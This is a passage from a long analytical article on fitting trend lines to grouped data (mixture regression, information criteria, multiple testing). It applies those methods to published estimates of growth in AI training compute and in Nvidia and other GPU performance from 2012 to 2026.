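They also propose a test of whether the common slope differs from the average slope by more than sampling error, and *Two-Way Mean Group Estimators for Heterogeneous Panel Models with Fixed T* (2025) develops a related test. If the common slope passes, it can still be a fair estimate of the average even when the groups' slopes differ. These tests rely on having many groups, but a typical plot of chips or AI models has only two to five. The average also describes only the growth rate of a typical group. In the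 example, neither 0.24 nor 0.4 is a good forecast for either group.

### Groups without labels

Sometimes a plot seems to contain two bands but nobody has recorded what separates them. A mixture of regressions estimates the lines and the memberships together. It assumes that each system belongs to group 1 with probability *π* and to group 2 otherwise, and that each group scatters normally around its own line. The probability density of a log value *y* at date *t* is then

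*p*(*y*) = *π* *N*(*y*; *a*₁ + *b*₁*t*, *σ*²) + (1 − *π*) *N*(*y*; *a*₂ + *b*₂*t*, *σ*²)

where *N*(*y*; *m*, *σ*²) is the height at *y* of a bell curve with mean *m* and variance *σ*². The usual fitting method is the expectation-maximization algorithm:

1. Guess two lines, a scatter and a value of *π*.
2. For each system, calculate the probability that it belongs to each line.
3. Refit both lines to all the systems by weighted least squares, using those probabilities as weights, and update *σ* and *π*.
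4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the fit stops improving.

If *π* is 0.5 and the scatter is 0.4 OOMs, a system 0.4 above the first line and 0.6 below the second has a 65% chance of belonging to the first, so it counts as 0.65 of a point in the first line's fit and 0.35 in the second's. The algorithm can stop at a poor solution, so analysts run it from many starting guesses. If each line has its own scatter, the analyst must also set a minimum scatter, because a line through exactly two points with almost no scatter gets an arbitrarily high likelihood.

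The usual way to choose the number of groups is an information criterion, which rewards fit and penalizes extra parameters. The Bayesian information criterion is

BIC = *k* ln(*n*) − 2 ln(*L*)

where *L* is the model's highest likelihood and *k* now also counts the scatter and the mixing probability. The model with the lowest value wins. One line has three parameters and the mixture above has six. With 40 systems, the mixture therefore has to raise ln(*L*) by more than 3 × ln(40)/2, or 5.5.

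Akaike's criterion, AIC, replaces the ln(*n*) in BIC with 2, which can change the result. In the labeled example of 40 systems, separate slopes reduce −2 ln(*L*) by 40 × ln(6/5.6), or 2.8. That is less than BIC's penalty of 3.7 but more than AIC's penalty of 2, so parallel lines have the lower BIC but separate lines have the lower AIC.

An F test on the groups that a mixture finds is invalid because the algorithm uses the outcome to form them. The ordinary likelihood-ratio test is also invalid, because the mixing proportion *π* has no meaning if the two lines are the same. The analyst can instead simulate many datasets from the fitted single line, fit both one line and a mixture to each, and count how often the mixture improves the fit by at least as much as it did in the real data.

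### Curves and breaks that look like groups

Even if a mixture of two lines fits the data clearly better than one straight line, that doesn't establish that there are two kinds of system. Suppose there is only one kind, and its growth speeds up steadily from 0.1 to 0.5 OOMs a year over ten years. A straight line fitted to the data has a slope of 0.3 OOMs a year and is 0.33 OOMs too low at both ends and 0.17 too high in the middle. If the scatter is small, a mixture of parallel lines can fit better by putting the earliest and latest systems in an upper group and the middle ones in a lower group. A sudden change in the growth rate can produce one "group" before the change and another after it. If the scatter around a single line is skewed, the outliers can also look like a small second group.

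Plotting each system's estimated group membership against its date helps to distinguish real groups from a single trend that curves or breaks. Real groups normally coexist for some years, and in those years the values form two clusters. If nearly all the systems from any given year are assigned to the same group, a curve or a break is the simpler explanation. The analyst should therefore compare the mixture's BIC with those of a straight line, a single curve, and a single line with a break.

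The problem remains even when the labels are known. If group A covers the first five years of the accelerating trend and group B the last five, their fitted slopes are 0.2 and 0.4, and the F test may well reject a shared line even though every system follows the same curve. Adding *t*² to all three models would account for that curve. But if the groups never overlap in time, telling a faster group from a general acceleration requires outside knowledge about the systems.

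### Finding groups in noise

An analyst who tests enough ways of grouping systems will eventually find a difference by chance. Gelman and colleagues calculate that if no effects exist, eight independent tests at the 5% level have a 34% chance of at least one false finding, and the later version of their paper gives 64% for 20 tests. Splitting the groups again quickly adds more tests. With five yes-or-no labels, there are five ways to split the data once and 40 ways to split one of the resulting halves by another label. If all 45 tests were independent, the chance of at least one false finding would be 90%. The real chance is lower because the tests reuse the same systems, but it's probably still far above 5%.

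The Bonferroni correction divides the significance level by the number of tests. With eight tests and a level of 0.05, each *p*-value (the chance of a result at least that extreme if no difference exists) would need to be below 0.00625. This limits false findings but makes real ones easier to miss. In the infant program, seven of the eight sites had significant effects before the correction and four afterwards.

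A less strict approach controls the false discovery rate, the expected share of false findings among all findings. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure sorts the *m* *p*-values from smallest to largest, finds the last one that is at most its rank times 0.05/*m*, and accepts it and all those before it. Suppose eight labels give *p*-values of 0.001, 0.008, 0.015, 0.021, 0.20, 0.35, 0.50 and 0.80. Bonferroni accepts only the first. Benjamini–Hochberg accepts the first four, because the fourth is the last to fall below its threshold, which is 4 × 0.00625 = 0.025.

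Both corrections require counting every test, including those the analyst tried and dropped. If the search was too informal to count, or covered every possible cutoff on a continuous measure such as chip size, the analyst can write it down as a fixed procedure and simulate it. Each simulation generates data from a single line with the real dates, labels and scatter, runs the whole search and records the largest *F*. If 180 of 1,000 simulated searches produce an *F* at least as large as the real one, the *p*-value is 0.18, even if a standard *F* table gives a much smaller value.

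Gelman and colleagues prefer not to correct *p*-values at all. They doubt that true differences are ever exactly zero, and they worry more about estimates that are far too large or have the wrong sign. Such errors are the more serious danger for forecasts too. Suppose eight groups all grow by 0.3 OOMs a year, with five yearly releases each and a scatter of 0.4 OOMs. Each estimated slope has a standard error of 0.13, so the highest of the eight estimates will average about 0.48 OOMs a year. An analyst who singled out that group would report doubling every seven or eight months instead of every year, and a five-year forecast would be about eight times too high.

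Partial pooling largely prevents this error when the groups are fixed in advance. The eight slopes would vary by about as much as expected from their standard errors, so the estimate of *τ* would usually be small and the model would pull the fastest group's slope most of the way back to 0.3. Partial pooling helps less if the analyst has already searched many possible divisions for the one with the most contrasting slopes, because the search also inflates the estimate of *τ*.

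## Training compute from 2012 to 2026: one trend or several

Three analyses published between 2018 and 2022 put the doubling time of AI training compute at 3.4 months, more than two years and about six months. Over five years, compute would grow by a factor of about 200,000 at the first rate, less than 6 at the second and about 1,000 at the third. The analysts used overlapping lists of systems, and their estimates differed partly because two of the analyses fitted a single trend line to all kinds of systems.

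### From 3.4 months to more than two years

The fastest estimate came from *AI and Compute* (2018), by Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez of OpenAI. From estimates for 15 systems, they found that training compute doubled every 3.4 months between 2012 and 2018, or grew about 11.5x a year. A later addendum by Girish Sastry and colleagues put the doubling time before 2012 at about two years. In 2022, Andrew Lohn and Micah Musser used the 3.4-month figure to project training costs and concluded that such growth was unsustainable and might already have begun to slow.

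Alex Lyzhov argued in 2021 that growth had stalled. Lyzhov added seven newer models to the list and compared the largest ones. GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in 2020, used only 1.5 times as much compute as AlphaGo Zero, a Go program and the largest system of 2017. By this measure, compute took more than two years to double.

Sevilla and colleagues had about three times as many models as earlier studies, and they attributed both results to small samples and the assumption of a single trend. In their account, the training compute of "regular-scale" models kept doubling every five to six months. In late 2015, companies also began to train large-scale models, which used about 100 times as much compute as the existing trend implied. Amodei and Hernandez's data ended soon after these models appeared, so their trend line ran from the regular-scale group up to the large-scale group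 and was too steep. Lyzhov started the comparison at one of the highest points in the large-scale group and found almost no growth.

### Doubling times before and after AlphaZero

Sevilla and colleagues split their data at December 2017 to compare it with Amodei and Hernandez's. DeepMind announced AlphaZero, a program that plays Go, chess and shogi, that month. The table shows doubling times in months, with 95% intervals. The earliest large-scale models date from September 2015.

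| Period | All models | Regular-scale | Large-scale |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| September 2012 to December 2017 | 3.7 (2.8–6.2) | 4.5 (3.2–7.8) | 3.0 (2.1–3.5) |
| December 2017 to February 2022 | 4.5 (3.3–7.1) | 4.2 (3.1–6.0) | 8.7 (5.4–14.6) |
| September 2012 to February 2022 | 5.7 (4.9–6.8) | 5.7 (5.0–6.8) | 10.7 (7.8–27.2) |

In both shorter periods, the doubling time for all models lies between the two groups' doubling times, so this is the mildest kind of composition effect and not a Simpson's paradox.

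The changing mix also explains less of the disagreement than the two-trend account suggests. The first row converts to slopes of 0.98 OOMs a year for all models, 0.80 for regular-scale models and 1.20 for large-scale ones. If each group's releases were spread evenly over its period, the weighted average of the two group slopes would be 0.82, a doubling every 4.4 months. The arrival of the large-scale group would then have shortened the doubling time from 4.4 months to 3.7. The choice of dates would have to account for more than half of the gap between 3.7 months and the 5.7 months for the whole period.

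With that choice, all three columns show slower growth over the whole period than in either half, which can happen only if the lines for the two halves don't meet. For all models, the first line reaches about 10^21 FLOP in December 2017, but the second starts at 5 × 10^19, 20 times lower. The arithmetic is the same as for a changing mix, with two periods in place of two groups. If an analyst ends a period just after several unusually large models, the line before the break ends high and the line after it starts low, so both look steep. Judging by the scatter, the 20-fold drop is roughly twice its standard error, so part of it may be chance.

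### One slowing trend or two separate ones

Sevilla and colleagues also describe a single-trend interpretation, in which training compute doubled about every four months until December 2017 and about every five months afterwards. The 20-fold drop counts against this interpretation, because a trend that only slowed would continue from the level it had reached. But the drop is also a problem for the two-trend interpretation, because the regular-scale line falls about fivefold at the same date and the large-scale line about 30-fold.

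They tentatively prefer two trends, partly because that reading seemed to predict developments after 2017 better. Lyzhov had shown that the fast single trend did not continue. The end of that trend is weak evidence for separate groups, because a slowdown within one group would look the same.

They also point to a jump in spending on some projects starting in 2016. Rough outside estimates put the cost of AlphaGo Zero at $35 million in 2017, AlphaStar (which plays the video game StarCraft II) at $12 million in 2019 and GPT-3 at $4.6 million in 2020. But these estimates fall nearly eightfold in three years, so they are at least as consistent with a few exceptional projects as with a lasting class of expensive models.

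Sevilla and colleagues also point out that the regular-scale trend continued undisturbed. Models of all kinds doubled every 5.3 months from 2010 to 2016, and regular-scale models doubled every 5.9 months from 2016 to 2022. The two lines meet at about 3 × 10^18 FLOP. But the threshold for large-scale models applied only from 2016, so only the earlier line includes its largest models. Without the split, the later line would start about three times higher. That gap could easily be noise, because the earlier line is fitted to just 20 widely scattered models and its end point is uncertain by roughly a factor of ten in either direction.

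After December 2017, training compute grew by 0.86 orders of magnitude a year for regular-scale models and 0.42 for large-scale models. The difference, about 2.5 standard errors, would be statistically significant in an ordinary test, but that test isn't valid here because compute determined which models were labelled large-scale.

The two trends could not both have lasted. In February 2022, the large-scale line was about 30 times higher than the regular-scale line, but the gap was shrinking by about 0.3 orders of magnitude a year and would have closed by early 2027. Average models can't overtake a group that by definition contains only exceptionally large ones, so the slow large-scale rate had to be temporary or wrong. Sevilla and colleagues accept that the slow growth might be noise. They also suggest possible causes, including the chip shortage of 2020–2022, the difficulty of building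 very large computing clusters, limited budgets, and large models that companies never disclosed.

### The 2024 revision

By 2024, Epoch AI had 333 compute estimates for notable models released since 2010, up from 98 in the 2022 study. It fitted separate trends for several groups, with mostly 90% intervals:

| Group | Period (to May 2024) | Growth a year | Doubling time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
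| Notable models | from 2010 | 4.1x (3.7–4.6) | 5.9 months |
| Frontier models | from 2010 | 5.3x (4.9–5.7) | 5.0 months |
| Frontier models, recent | from about 2018 | 4.2x (3.6–4.9) | 5.8 months |
| Notable language models | from June 2017 | 9.5x (7.4–12.2) | 3.7 months |
| Top ten language models, recent | from about mid-2020 | 5.0x (3.1–7.3) | 5.2 months |
| OpenAI's top models | from August 2017 | 5.3x (2.5–10.2) | 5.0 months |
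| Google DeepMind's top models | from July 2012 | 4.9x (3.8–6.1) | 5.2 months |
| Meta AI's top models | from July 2015 | 7.1x (4.8–10.1) | 4.2 months |

Epoch AI puts recent growth in training compute at 4–5x a year. The rows for individual companies help support this figure, because a model's developer is known before anyone measures its compute. The companies' intervals overlap, so there is no clear sign that the industry trend combines very different rates at these three companies.

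The 5.3x annual growth rate for frontier models averages a faster period and a slower one. Epoch AI compared a straight line with a line whose slope could change once, and the second had a BIC 21 points lower, which is strong evidence that the growth rate changed. Growth slowed to 4.2x a year around 2018, although the 80% interval for the date runs from October 2016 to August 2019. Extending the 5.3x trend for five years would forecast about three times as much growth as extending the 4.2x trend.

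Epoch AI suggests that developers before 2018 had far more computing power than they used. Once they saw that larger models worked better, they could increase training compute quickly on small clusters of chips. Beyond about 10^22 FLOP, they needed large dedicated clusters, which took longer to build. Epoch AI is not confident in this explanation, but it would account for the slowdown without assuming a second class of models.

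The gap between the growth rates of frontier models and notable models also depends on the period. In data up to June 2020, training compute grew 6.9x a year for frontier models and 3.2x for notable models. With four more years of data, the rates were 5.3x and 4.1x. The recent frontier rate is almost the same as the long-run rate for all notable models, though an analyst in 2020 could have concluded that the largest models were rapidly outgrowing the rest.

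Reports of these rates sometimes confuse the groups. Space War's *Training compute for notable AI models is doubling roughly every five months* (2026) repeats a figure from Stanford University's 2025 AI Index. The headline applies the figure to notable models, but the page's summary applies it to frontier models. Doubling every five months is 5.3x growth a year, which matches Epoch AI's long-run rate for frontier models but is outside its interval for notable models.

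### Two Go programs and the recent growth rate

Epoch AI left AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero out of its estimate of 4.2x a year. Both used far more compute than other systems of 2017 and came out close to the date of the slowdown. Including them raises the end of the earlier trend line and the start of the later one, so growth looks faster before 2018 and slower afterwards, at 3.3x a year. Over five years, compute would grow about 400 times at that rate, compared with about 1,300 times at 4.2x a year.

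The effect depends on the type of line, however. Epoch AI also fitted lines that could jump to a new level at the break as well as change slope:

| Recent growth of frontier models | Slope changes, no jump | Slope changes, jump allowed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| With the two AlphaGo systems | 3.3x (2.8–4.1) | 4.4x (3.7–5.3) |
| Without them | 4.2x (3.6–4.9) | 4.8x (3.8–6.0) |

The line with a jump has the lower BIC, by about 6, when the AlphaGo systems are included, but the line without a jump has the lower BIC, by about 2, when they are excluded. Choosing the line with the lower BIC in each case gives similar estimates, 4.4x with the AlphaGo systems and 4.2x without them. The 3.3x figure comes from forcing a continuous line through data with two very high points next to the break.

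Epoch AI excludes the pair because they are unlike most modern AI systems. They learned by reinforcement learning (trial and error with rewards), and most of their training compute went into simulating games. This is a better reason to exclude them than their size, because it doesn't depend on where they fall on the plot. But a consistent rule would exclude every game-playing system trained this way, not just the two that distort the line. The distinction is also weaker now, because companies train their leading language models with large amounts of reinforcement learning too.

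### How language models caught up

The 9.5x annual growth rate for notable language models is the clearest example of a rate that could not last. Language models started well below the largest AI systems and rose quickly as the field gained popularity. A group growing 10x a year gains a factor of 2 each year on a frontier growing 5x a year, so it can close an eightfold gap in three years. Once it catches up, it can keep growing 10x a year only if the frontier speeds up.

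Epoch AI found that growth in training compute among the ten largest language models slowed around mid-2020, close to the release of GPT-3, though the interval for the date runs from April 2019 to December 2021. A single line through the top ten for 2017–2024 rises by 10x a year, but the rate after the slowdown was about 5.0x. A forecast that extended a 9.5x trend from mid-2020 would have been about 13 times too high after four years. The 5.0x estimate is uncertain. It rises to 6.7x if the fit allows a jump, and Epoch AI accepts that the evidence is consistent with growth of up to 7x a year.

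Epoch AI found no clear slowdown among notable language models as a whole, and a single straight line had the lowest BIC. Average training compute may have kept rising faster than compute at the top because ordinary language models were still catching up with the leaders, which they can't do indefinitely.

The catch-up also helps to explain Lyzhov's result. The record rose only 1.5-fold between AlphaGo Zero, a game-playing system, and GPT-3, a language model, although language models were growing very quickly in those years. The change in the record therefore greatly understates the growth of language models over that period.

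### What remains of the 2022 division

The estimated growth rate of training compute for ordinary models has changed little with more data. The 2022 data gave 4.4x a year for all notable models since 2010, and the much larger 2024 dataset gave 4.1x. There is also good evidence that growth slowed in the second half of the 2010s for the models using the most compute.

The slow rate for large-scale models has not held up. Sevilla and colleagues estimated growth of 2.3x a year for 2016–2022, with an interval from 1.6x to 3.0x, while Epoch AI's recent frontier rate has an interval from 3.6x to 4.9x. Part of this difference comes from the new definition of the group and part from the two extra years. But the 2022 estimate was also fragile, because it relied on about 20 models and the AlphaGo systems were near the beginning of the series. In Sevilla and colleagues' own analysis of record-setting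 models, growth barely slowed when AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero were excluded. Records then doubled every 7.5 months from 2016 to 2022, compared with every 7.2 months from 2009 to 2016.

It is still unclear whether there were ever two distinct populations of AI models. In 2024 Epoch AI compared straight lines, lines with breaks and accelerating curves, but it did not test two coexisting bands. It therefore showed that the frontier can be described without the division, but did not rule the division out. For forecasting the largest models, a single frontier trend with a slowdown around 2018 is simpler and uses more data. The two-band model would be worth using again only if someone could identify the upper band from budgets or another label fixed before training.

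### What has driven growth since 2018

In a separate analysis of the ten largest models at each date since 2018, Epoch AI estimated that training compute grew 4.2x a year, with 80% of resampled estimates between 3.7x and 4.6x. The result was similar for the top five and the top 15, and for starting years from 2017 to 2019. Epoch AI also estimated that the speed of each chip grew 1.4x a year, the number of chips 1.7x and the length of training runs 1.5x. These multiply to somewhat less than 4.2x because Epoch AI lacks some of the figures for many models.

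Developers can't keep lengthening training runs by half every year, because a run that takes too long produces an outdated model. If run length stopped growing and the other two trends continued, training compute would grow only about 2.4x a year. That is close to the growth in chip supply. Josh You found in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5x a year since 2024. A company can still grow its largest run faster than that by buying a larger share of the chips or using more of its chips for one run.

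### Leading models below 10^26 operations

All these trends define the frontier by compute. In December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that most of the Claude models Anthropic released that year used less than 10^26 operations in training, including some that advanced the frontier. This is a strong reason to doubt that the models with the most compute are still the leading ones. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports his explanation that rapid progress in algorithms has made training compute an insufficient indicator of what a model can do.

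The figure is low compared with the earlier trend. Epoch AI estimated that Google's Gemini Ultra, from December 2023, used 5 × 10^25 FLOP. If compute had grown 4.2x a year from there, the largest model of December 2026 would have used about 3.7 × 10^27 FLOP, 37 times the 10^26 mark. The Claude models below that mark used less than twice as much compute as Gemini Ultra had three years before.

Willison (2025) quotes a correction by the business professor Ethan Mollick, whom Anthropic had contacted to say that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was not a 10^26 FLOP model and had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train, but that future models would be much bigger. Those later models may well have been much bigger even if they stayed under 10^26 FLOP, since a model can be many times larger than Claude 3.7 Sonnet without reaching that level.

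Kaplan's statement covers most of one company's released models, and he didn't say which ones, so it doesn't show that the largest training runs have stopped growing. In the discussion under *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), the commenter Vladimir Nesov pointed out that Anthropic's biggest models, Mythos and Fable, could still have used more than 10^26. The same discussion cites a clarification from Anthropic's Sam McCandlish that the figure includes training done after pretraining (the stage in which a model learns to predict text). Reinforcement learning therefore doesn't add a large amount of uncounted compute.

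According to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese news report on Kaplan's article, he still calls compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because companies need it for experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning. But he thinks a developer might in future stay at the frontier without any single run above 10^26. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* estimates that Anthropic's spending on compute is growing 4x a year. A company's total compute can therefore grow quickly while many of its best models come from fairly modest runs.

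The ten models trained with the most compute may no longer be the leading models. In the GPT-3 era, an analyst could treat the two groups as the same without much harm. Now a Claude model that advances the frontier could miss the top ten, while a less capable model from a less efficient developer gets in. A trend line through the top ten would still correctly describe the largest training runs, but it would no longer show how much compute a developer needs to lead.

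Fixed compute thresholds have the same problem. 机器之心 notes that California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, both AI safety laws, use 10^26 FLOP to help define the models they cover. Some of the most capable models of 2026 fall below that threshold. Since June 2026, Anthropic has argued for lowering it to 10^25 for large developers, and Kaplan's disclosure supports that position.

According to 机器之心, McCandlish also wrote that people tend to overestimate the compute needed to train Anthropic's models. Nesov had guessed in *model size scaling in 2023 2031* that a model with 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP was probably Mythos 5. After the disclosure, he lowered several of his estimates and considered a scenario in which Fable 5 used 3 × 10^26. Companies now publish few training details, so compute databases rely partly on outside estimates, and errors concentrated in recent years distort the fitted trend.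 If the estimates for a third of the models in the last two years of an eight-year series were four times too high, the fitted slope would be too steep by about 0.03 OOMs a year, and true growth of 3.9x a year would appear as 4.2x. That error is small when estimating the long-run rate but much larger when trying to detect a recent change.

To find how much compute a leading model takes, an analyst should choose the leading models by capability and then plot their compute. This line could be nearly flat while the top-ten line continues to rise, because better algorithms reduce the compute needed for a given capability. A forecast of chip demand should not rely on either line alone, since much of the compute goes into experiments and other work outside the final training run.

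## Chip trends that mix classes, number formats and market segments

Forecasts of training compute depend partly on how fast chips improve, and published growth rates for the speed of graphics chips range from 23% to 138% a year. These rates are based on different sets of chips and different kinds of arithmetic.

### The 2022 study of 470 graphics chips

In 2022, Epoch AI merged two datasets into a list of 470 graphics processing units (GPUs) that AMD, Intel and Nvidia released between 2006 and 2021. Epoch AI measured price-performance in 32-bit floating-point (FP32) operations per second per dollar.

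| Chips | Number | Doubling time in years (95% interval) | OOMs a year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All | 470 | 2.46 (2.24–2.72) | 0.122 |
| Used in machine learning | 26 | 2.07 (1.54–3.13) | 0.146 |
| Best price-performance of each month | 57 | 2.95 (2.54–3.52) | 0.102 |

The machine-learning chips seem to improve fastest, but their interval easily includes the rate for all chips. Epoch AI suggested that laboratories may have spent more on top GPUs over time, in which case the faster rate would reflect their buying decisions rather than faster hardware progress. The data fit this explanation, because the older machine-learning chips had average price-performance for their time and the newest were among the best. Over ten years, the two rates differ by a factor of only 1.7, so a gradual move from average cards to cards 1.7 times better would produce the whole difference. Epoch AI therefore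 considered a doubling time of about 2.5 years the more reliable measure of hardware progress.

The bottom row selects on the outcome, since it keeps only the card with the most operations per dollar in each month. The slower growth could mean that the best cards improved more slowly, that later months had fewer cards, or that the cards had become more alike.

One of the study's authors later wrote that FP32 was the wrong measure for modern machine learning, and that the team had known this at the time. FP32 performance leaves out lower-precision formats and tensor cores, which multiply whole blocks of numbers at once. The author had concluded from the study that computing power was growing more slowly than Moore's law (a doubling every two years), but came to think the effective rate was probably faster.

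Epoch AI's *Trends in machine learning hardware* (2023) shows how FP32 can mislead. AMD's Radeon RX 7900 XTX, a consumer card, had the best FP32 price-performance of any chip in the dataset. But Nvidia's RTX 4090 delivered about ten times as many operations per dollar in a 4-bit format, which is precise enough for some machine-learning work.

### Keeping to one class of chip

In *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*, Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026) tracked 102 datacenter GPUs released between 2007 and 2025. They excluded consumer cards because many of the differences between them concern graphics and displays, which have little to do with computing. They also expected new designs to appear mostly in the more expensive products. In their view, studies covering many makers and classes give too much weight to chips few AI developers use, while Nvidia has over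 90% of datacenter GPU sales.

The choice of chip class can even change the direction of a trend. The economist Martin Baily and colleagues analyzed a database of mobile, desktop, workstation and datacenter GPUs and found that FP32 performance grew 23% a year while prices fell 1% a year. Del Sozzo and colleagues compare this with their own results for Nvidia's datacenter chips alone, where performance grew 51% a year and prices rose 15% a year. Baily's group left out tensor cores, which explains part of the gap in performance growth, but the opposite price trends come mainly from the choice of chips.

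Even the datacenter class is mixed. Some of its cards use chips from Nvidia's desktop and workstation designs, which have very few units for 64-bit arithmetic (FP64), the high-precision format common in scientific computing. In Nvidia's 2020 generation, the GA100 chip has 32 FP64 units in each streaming multiprocessor, the block repeated across a GPU, while the GA102 has 2. Del Sozzo and colleagues split the chips at 8 FP64 units per block and fitted each group separately.

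| FP64 units per block | Chips | FP64 growth a year | Doubling time | Average FP64 operations per second |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| More than 8 | 66 | 40.1% | 2.05 years | 16.1 trillion |
| 8 or fewer | 33 | 20.1% | 3.79 years | 0.6 trillion |

The two groups' averages differ by about 1.4 OOMs, so a pooled FP64 line would be very sensitive to the mix. If the share of chips with few FP64 units rose by 3 percentage points a year, the pooled slope would fall by about 0.04 OOMs a year, compared with a slope of 0.15 OOMs a year for the upper group.

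The number of FP64 units partly determines FP64 performance, so this split nearly groups chips by the outcome. But designers choose the number of units per block before anyone measures a chip's speed, and designs like the GA100 and GA102 are far from the threshold, on opposite sides.

A forecaster also has to guess which group the next flagship will belong to. Among Nvidia's best chips of each year, FP64 performance peaked with the H100 in 2022 and then declined. The B300, Nvidia's best chip of 2025, has so few FP64 units that it belongs in the lower group. AMD's best chip of that year had about 63 times the B300's FP64 performance. Extending the 2.05-year doubling time to Nvidia's 2025 flagship would have produced a forecast that was far too high, even though the line fitted the upper group well.

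### Two kinds of memory

The same dataset clearly shows a pooled slope outside the range of its groups' slopes. Older datacenter GPUs, and those based on desktop designs, use GDDR memory. In 2016 Nvidia began using high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which is faster and more expensive, in its main datacenter chips.

| Growth a year | GDDR chips | HBM chips | All chips |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Memory size | 18.1% | 31.8% | 23.4% |
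| Memory bandwidth | 12.7% | 26.8% | 22.6% |
| Size per dollar | 11.4% | between 9.0% and 11.4% | 9.0% |
| Bandwidth per dollar | 4.6% | between 4.6% and 7.8% | 7.8% |

In the first two rows, the pooled rate lies between the group rates. But in the pooled data, size per dollar grew more slowly than in either group, and bandwidth per dollar grew faster than in either.

The likely reason is that chips with HBM cost more and had higher bandwidth but not more memory. The first HBM chips could move 732 gigabytes a second, compared with 333 for the best GDDR chip of the previous generation, but they held 16 gigabytes and that chip held 32. Their arrival therefore lowered the pooled trend for size per dollar and raised the one for bandwidth per dollar. The differences are small, and Del Sozzo and colleagues note that the three lines for each measure almost overlap. But the same chips biased one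 slope downward and the other upward, so an analyst who finds a composition effect in one measure can't assume it has the same sign in another.

### The best chip of each year

Del Sozzo and colleagues also fitted trends to the best chip of each year. They considered only chips with a published price and chose the one with the highest average peak performance across FP16 (16-bit), FP32 and FP64.

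| Growth a year | Best chip of each year | Whole line-up |
| --- | --- | --- |
| FP16 performance | 68.7% | 62.3% |
| Release price | 22.7% | 14.8% |
| Power | 8.6% | 4.6% |
| FP16 performance per dollar | 37.5% | 40.8% |

The best chips improved faster than the whole line-up, but the gap in price grew even faster than the gap in performance. Over 18 years, growth of 22.7% a year multiplies a price by about 40, while 14.8% multiplies it by 12. As a result, performance per dollar grew faster for the whole line-up than for the best chips. (The 37.5% for the best chips is 1.687 divided by 1.227.) The last row suits a buyer with a fixed budget, and the first suits someone who wants to know the most that a single chip can do.

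The power figures need more caution, because a straight line explains only 16% of the variance in power across the whole line-up, compared with 73% for the best chips alone. A standard server card can draw only about 300 watts, and 60 of the 102 chips are rated between 200 and 300 watts. The flagships exceed this limit by using special power supplies and connections, and the B300 is rated at 1,100 watts. The overall growth rate of 4.6% a year, a doubling every 15 years, therefore describes neither the ordinary cards nor the flagships.

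### Do tensor cores belong in the trend?

The biggest disagreement about chip progress is about number formats. A chip can do more operations per second if each number has fewer bits, because the circuits are smaller and there is less data to move. Nvidia added hardware for FP16 in 2016, tensor cores for FP16 in 2017, and tensor cores for a format close to FP32 in 2020. An ordinary core does one multiplication and addition per clock cycle, while each of the first tensor cores did 64.

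Epoch AI separates these changes from the underlying trend. In its 2023 study of 47 chips used in machine learning, FP32 performance doubled every 2.3 years. *The computational performance of machine learning hardware has doubled every 2.3 years* (Rahman, 2024) found a similar rate for FP16, 36% a year, and treated tensor cores and new formats as additional improvements. The 2023 study had tensor-core FP16 figures for only eight chips, too few for a trend line, so Epoch AI compared formats on the same chip. FP16 on tensor cores was about 8 times as fast as ordinary FP32 on average, and about 15 times as fast on the H100. A gain of 8 times is three doublings, or about seven years of progress at the FP32 rate.

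The case for this approach is that a developer gets the gain from a switch only once. AI Impacts' *2019 recent trends in GPU price per FLOPS* (2020) had already raised this concern. It estimated that the price of a given amount of computing fell tenfold in about 17 years for FP32, 10 years for FP16 and 5 years for tensor cores' combined multiply-and-add operations. AI Impacts suggested that the lower-precision rates might be a "catching up" effect, as designers gave those formats more of the chip's area, rather than a sign of more fundamental progress. Epoch AI also doubted the fastest rate because it came from only nine data points.

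Del Sozzo and colleagues argue that ordinary cores and tensor cores belong in one trend because they compete for the same area on the chip. Nvidia can remove ordinary FP64 cores to make room for tensor cores, as it did in the B300, and a separate trend for ordinary cores would make this choice look like a lack of progress. Because the speeds of the two kinds can't be added together, Del Sozzo and colleagues use whichever is faster at a given precision. For chips made before 2016, they use FP32 speeds in place of FP16, because those chips had no faster way to do 16-bit calculations.

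With this method, FP16 performance grew 62% a year, 26 percentage points faster than Epoch AI's 36%. Del Sozzo and colleagues put the gap with earlier studies at 26 to 37 points, but the 37 matches their own rate with sparsity (73%) minus the same 36%. The sparsity feature doubles a chip's peak speed if at least two of every four numbers are zero. Epoch AI's rate excludes it, so 26 points is the fairer comparison.

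Del Sozzo and colleagues attribute the gap both to the way they group formats and to Epoch AI's wider range of devices, but they don't say how much each contributes. The earlier formula for a changing mix gives a rough estimate. If releases are spread evenly from 2007 to 2025 and all chips gain a factor of 8 when tensor cores arrive in 2017, the fitted slope rises by about 0.07 OOMs a year. Epoch AI's FP32 rate, which they give as 28% a year, would become 52%, and its FP16 rate of 36% would become 61%. Joining the formats could therefore account for most or nearly all of the gap.

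This matters for forecasts because the 62% rate includes a jump that has already happened. Between the V100 in 2017 and the B300 in 2025, which both have tensor cores, peak FP16 performance rose about 21-fold, or 45% a year. Over five years, performance would grow 11-fold at 62% a year but only about 6-fold at 45%. The 45% rate is based on just two chips, and part of it reflects Nvidia's recent decision to put two pieces of silicon in one GPU. Still, it is a better starting point for a forecast that assumes no further jump of the same size. Del Sozzo and colleagues doubt that the rates they measured will continue.

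Epoch AI's series doesn't separate the formats completely. The table behind its FP16 trend lists the same speed for Nvidia's B200 with and without tensor cores, and does the same for AMD's MI300X, whereas the H100's two entries differ by a factor of more than seven. The B200 therefore appears 17 times as fast as the H100 in the ordinary FP16 column, compared with 2.2 times in the tensor-core column. If such entries went into the fit, the 36% already includes some of the gain that Epoch AI meant to count separately.

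### Huang's law

Nvidia's own figures are much higher. Huang's law, named after the company's chief executive, Jensen Huang, is the claim that GPUs improve far faster than Moore's law predicts. It has no fixed form, and Epoch AI's 2022 study used an early version, a 25-fold improvement every five years, or 90% a year.

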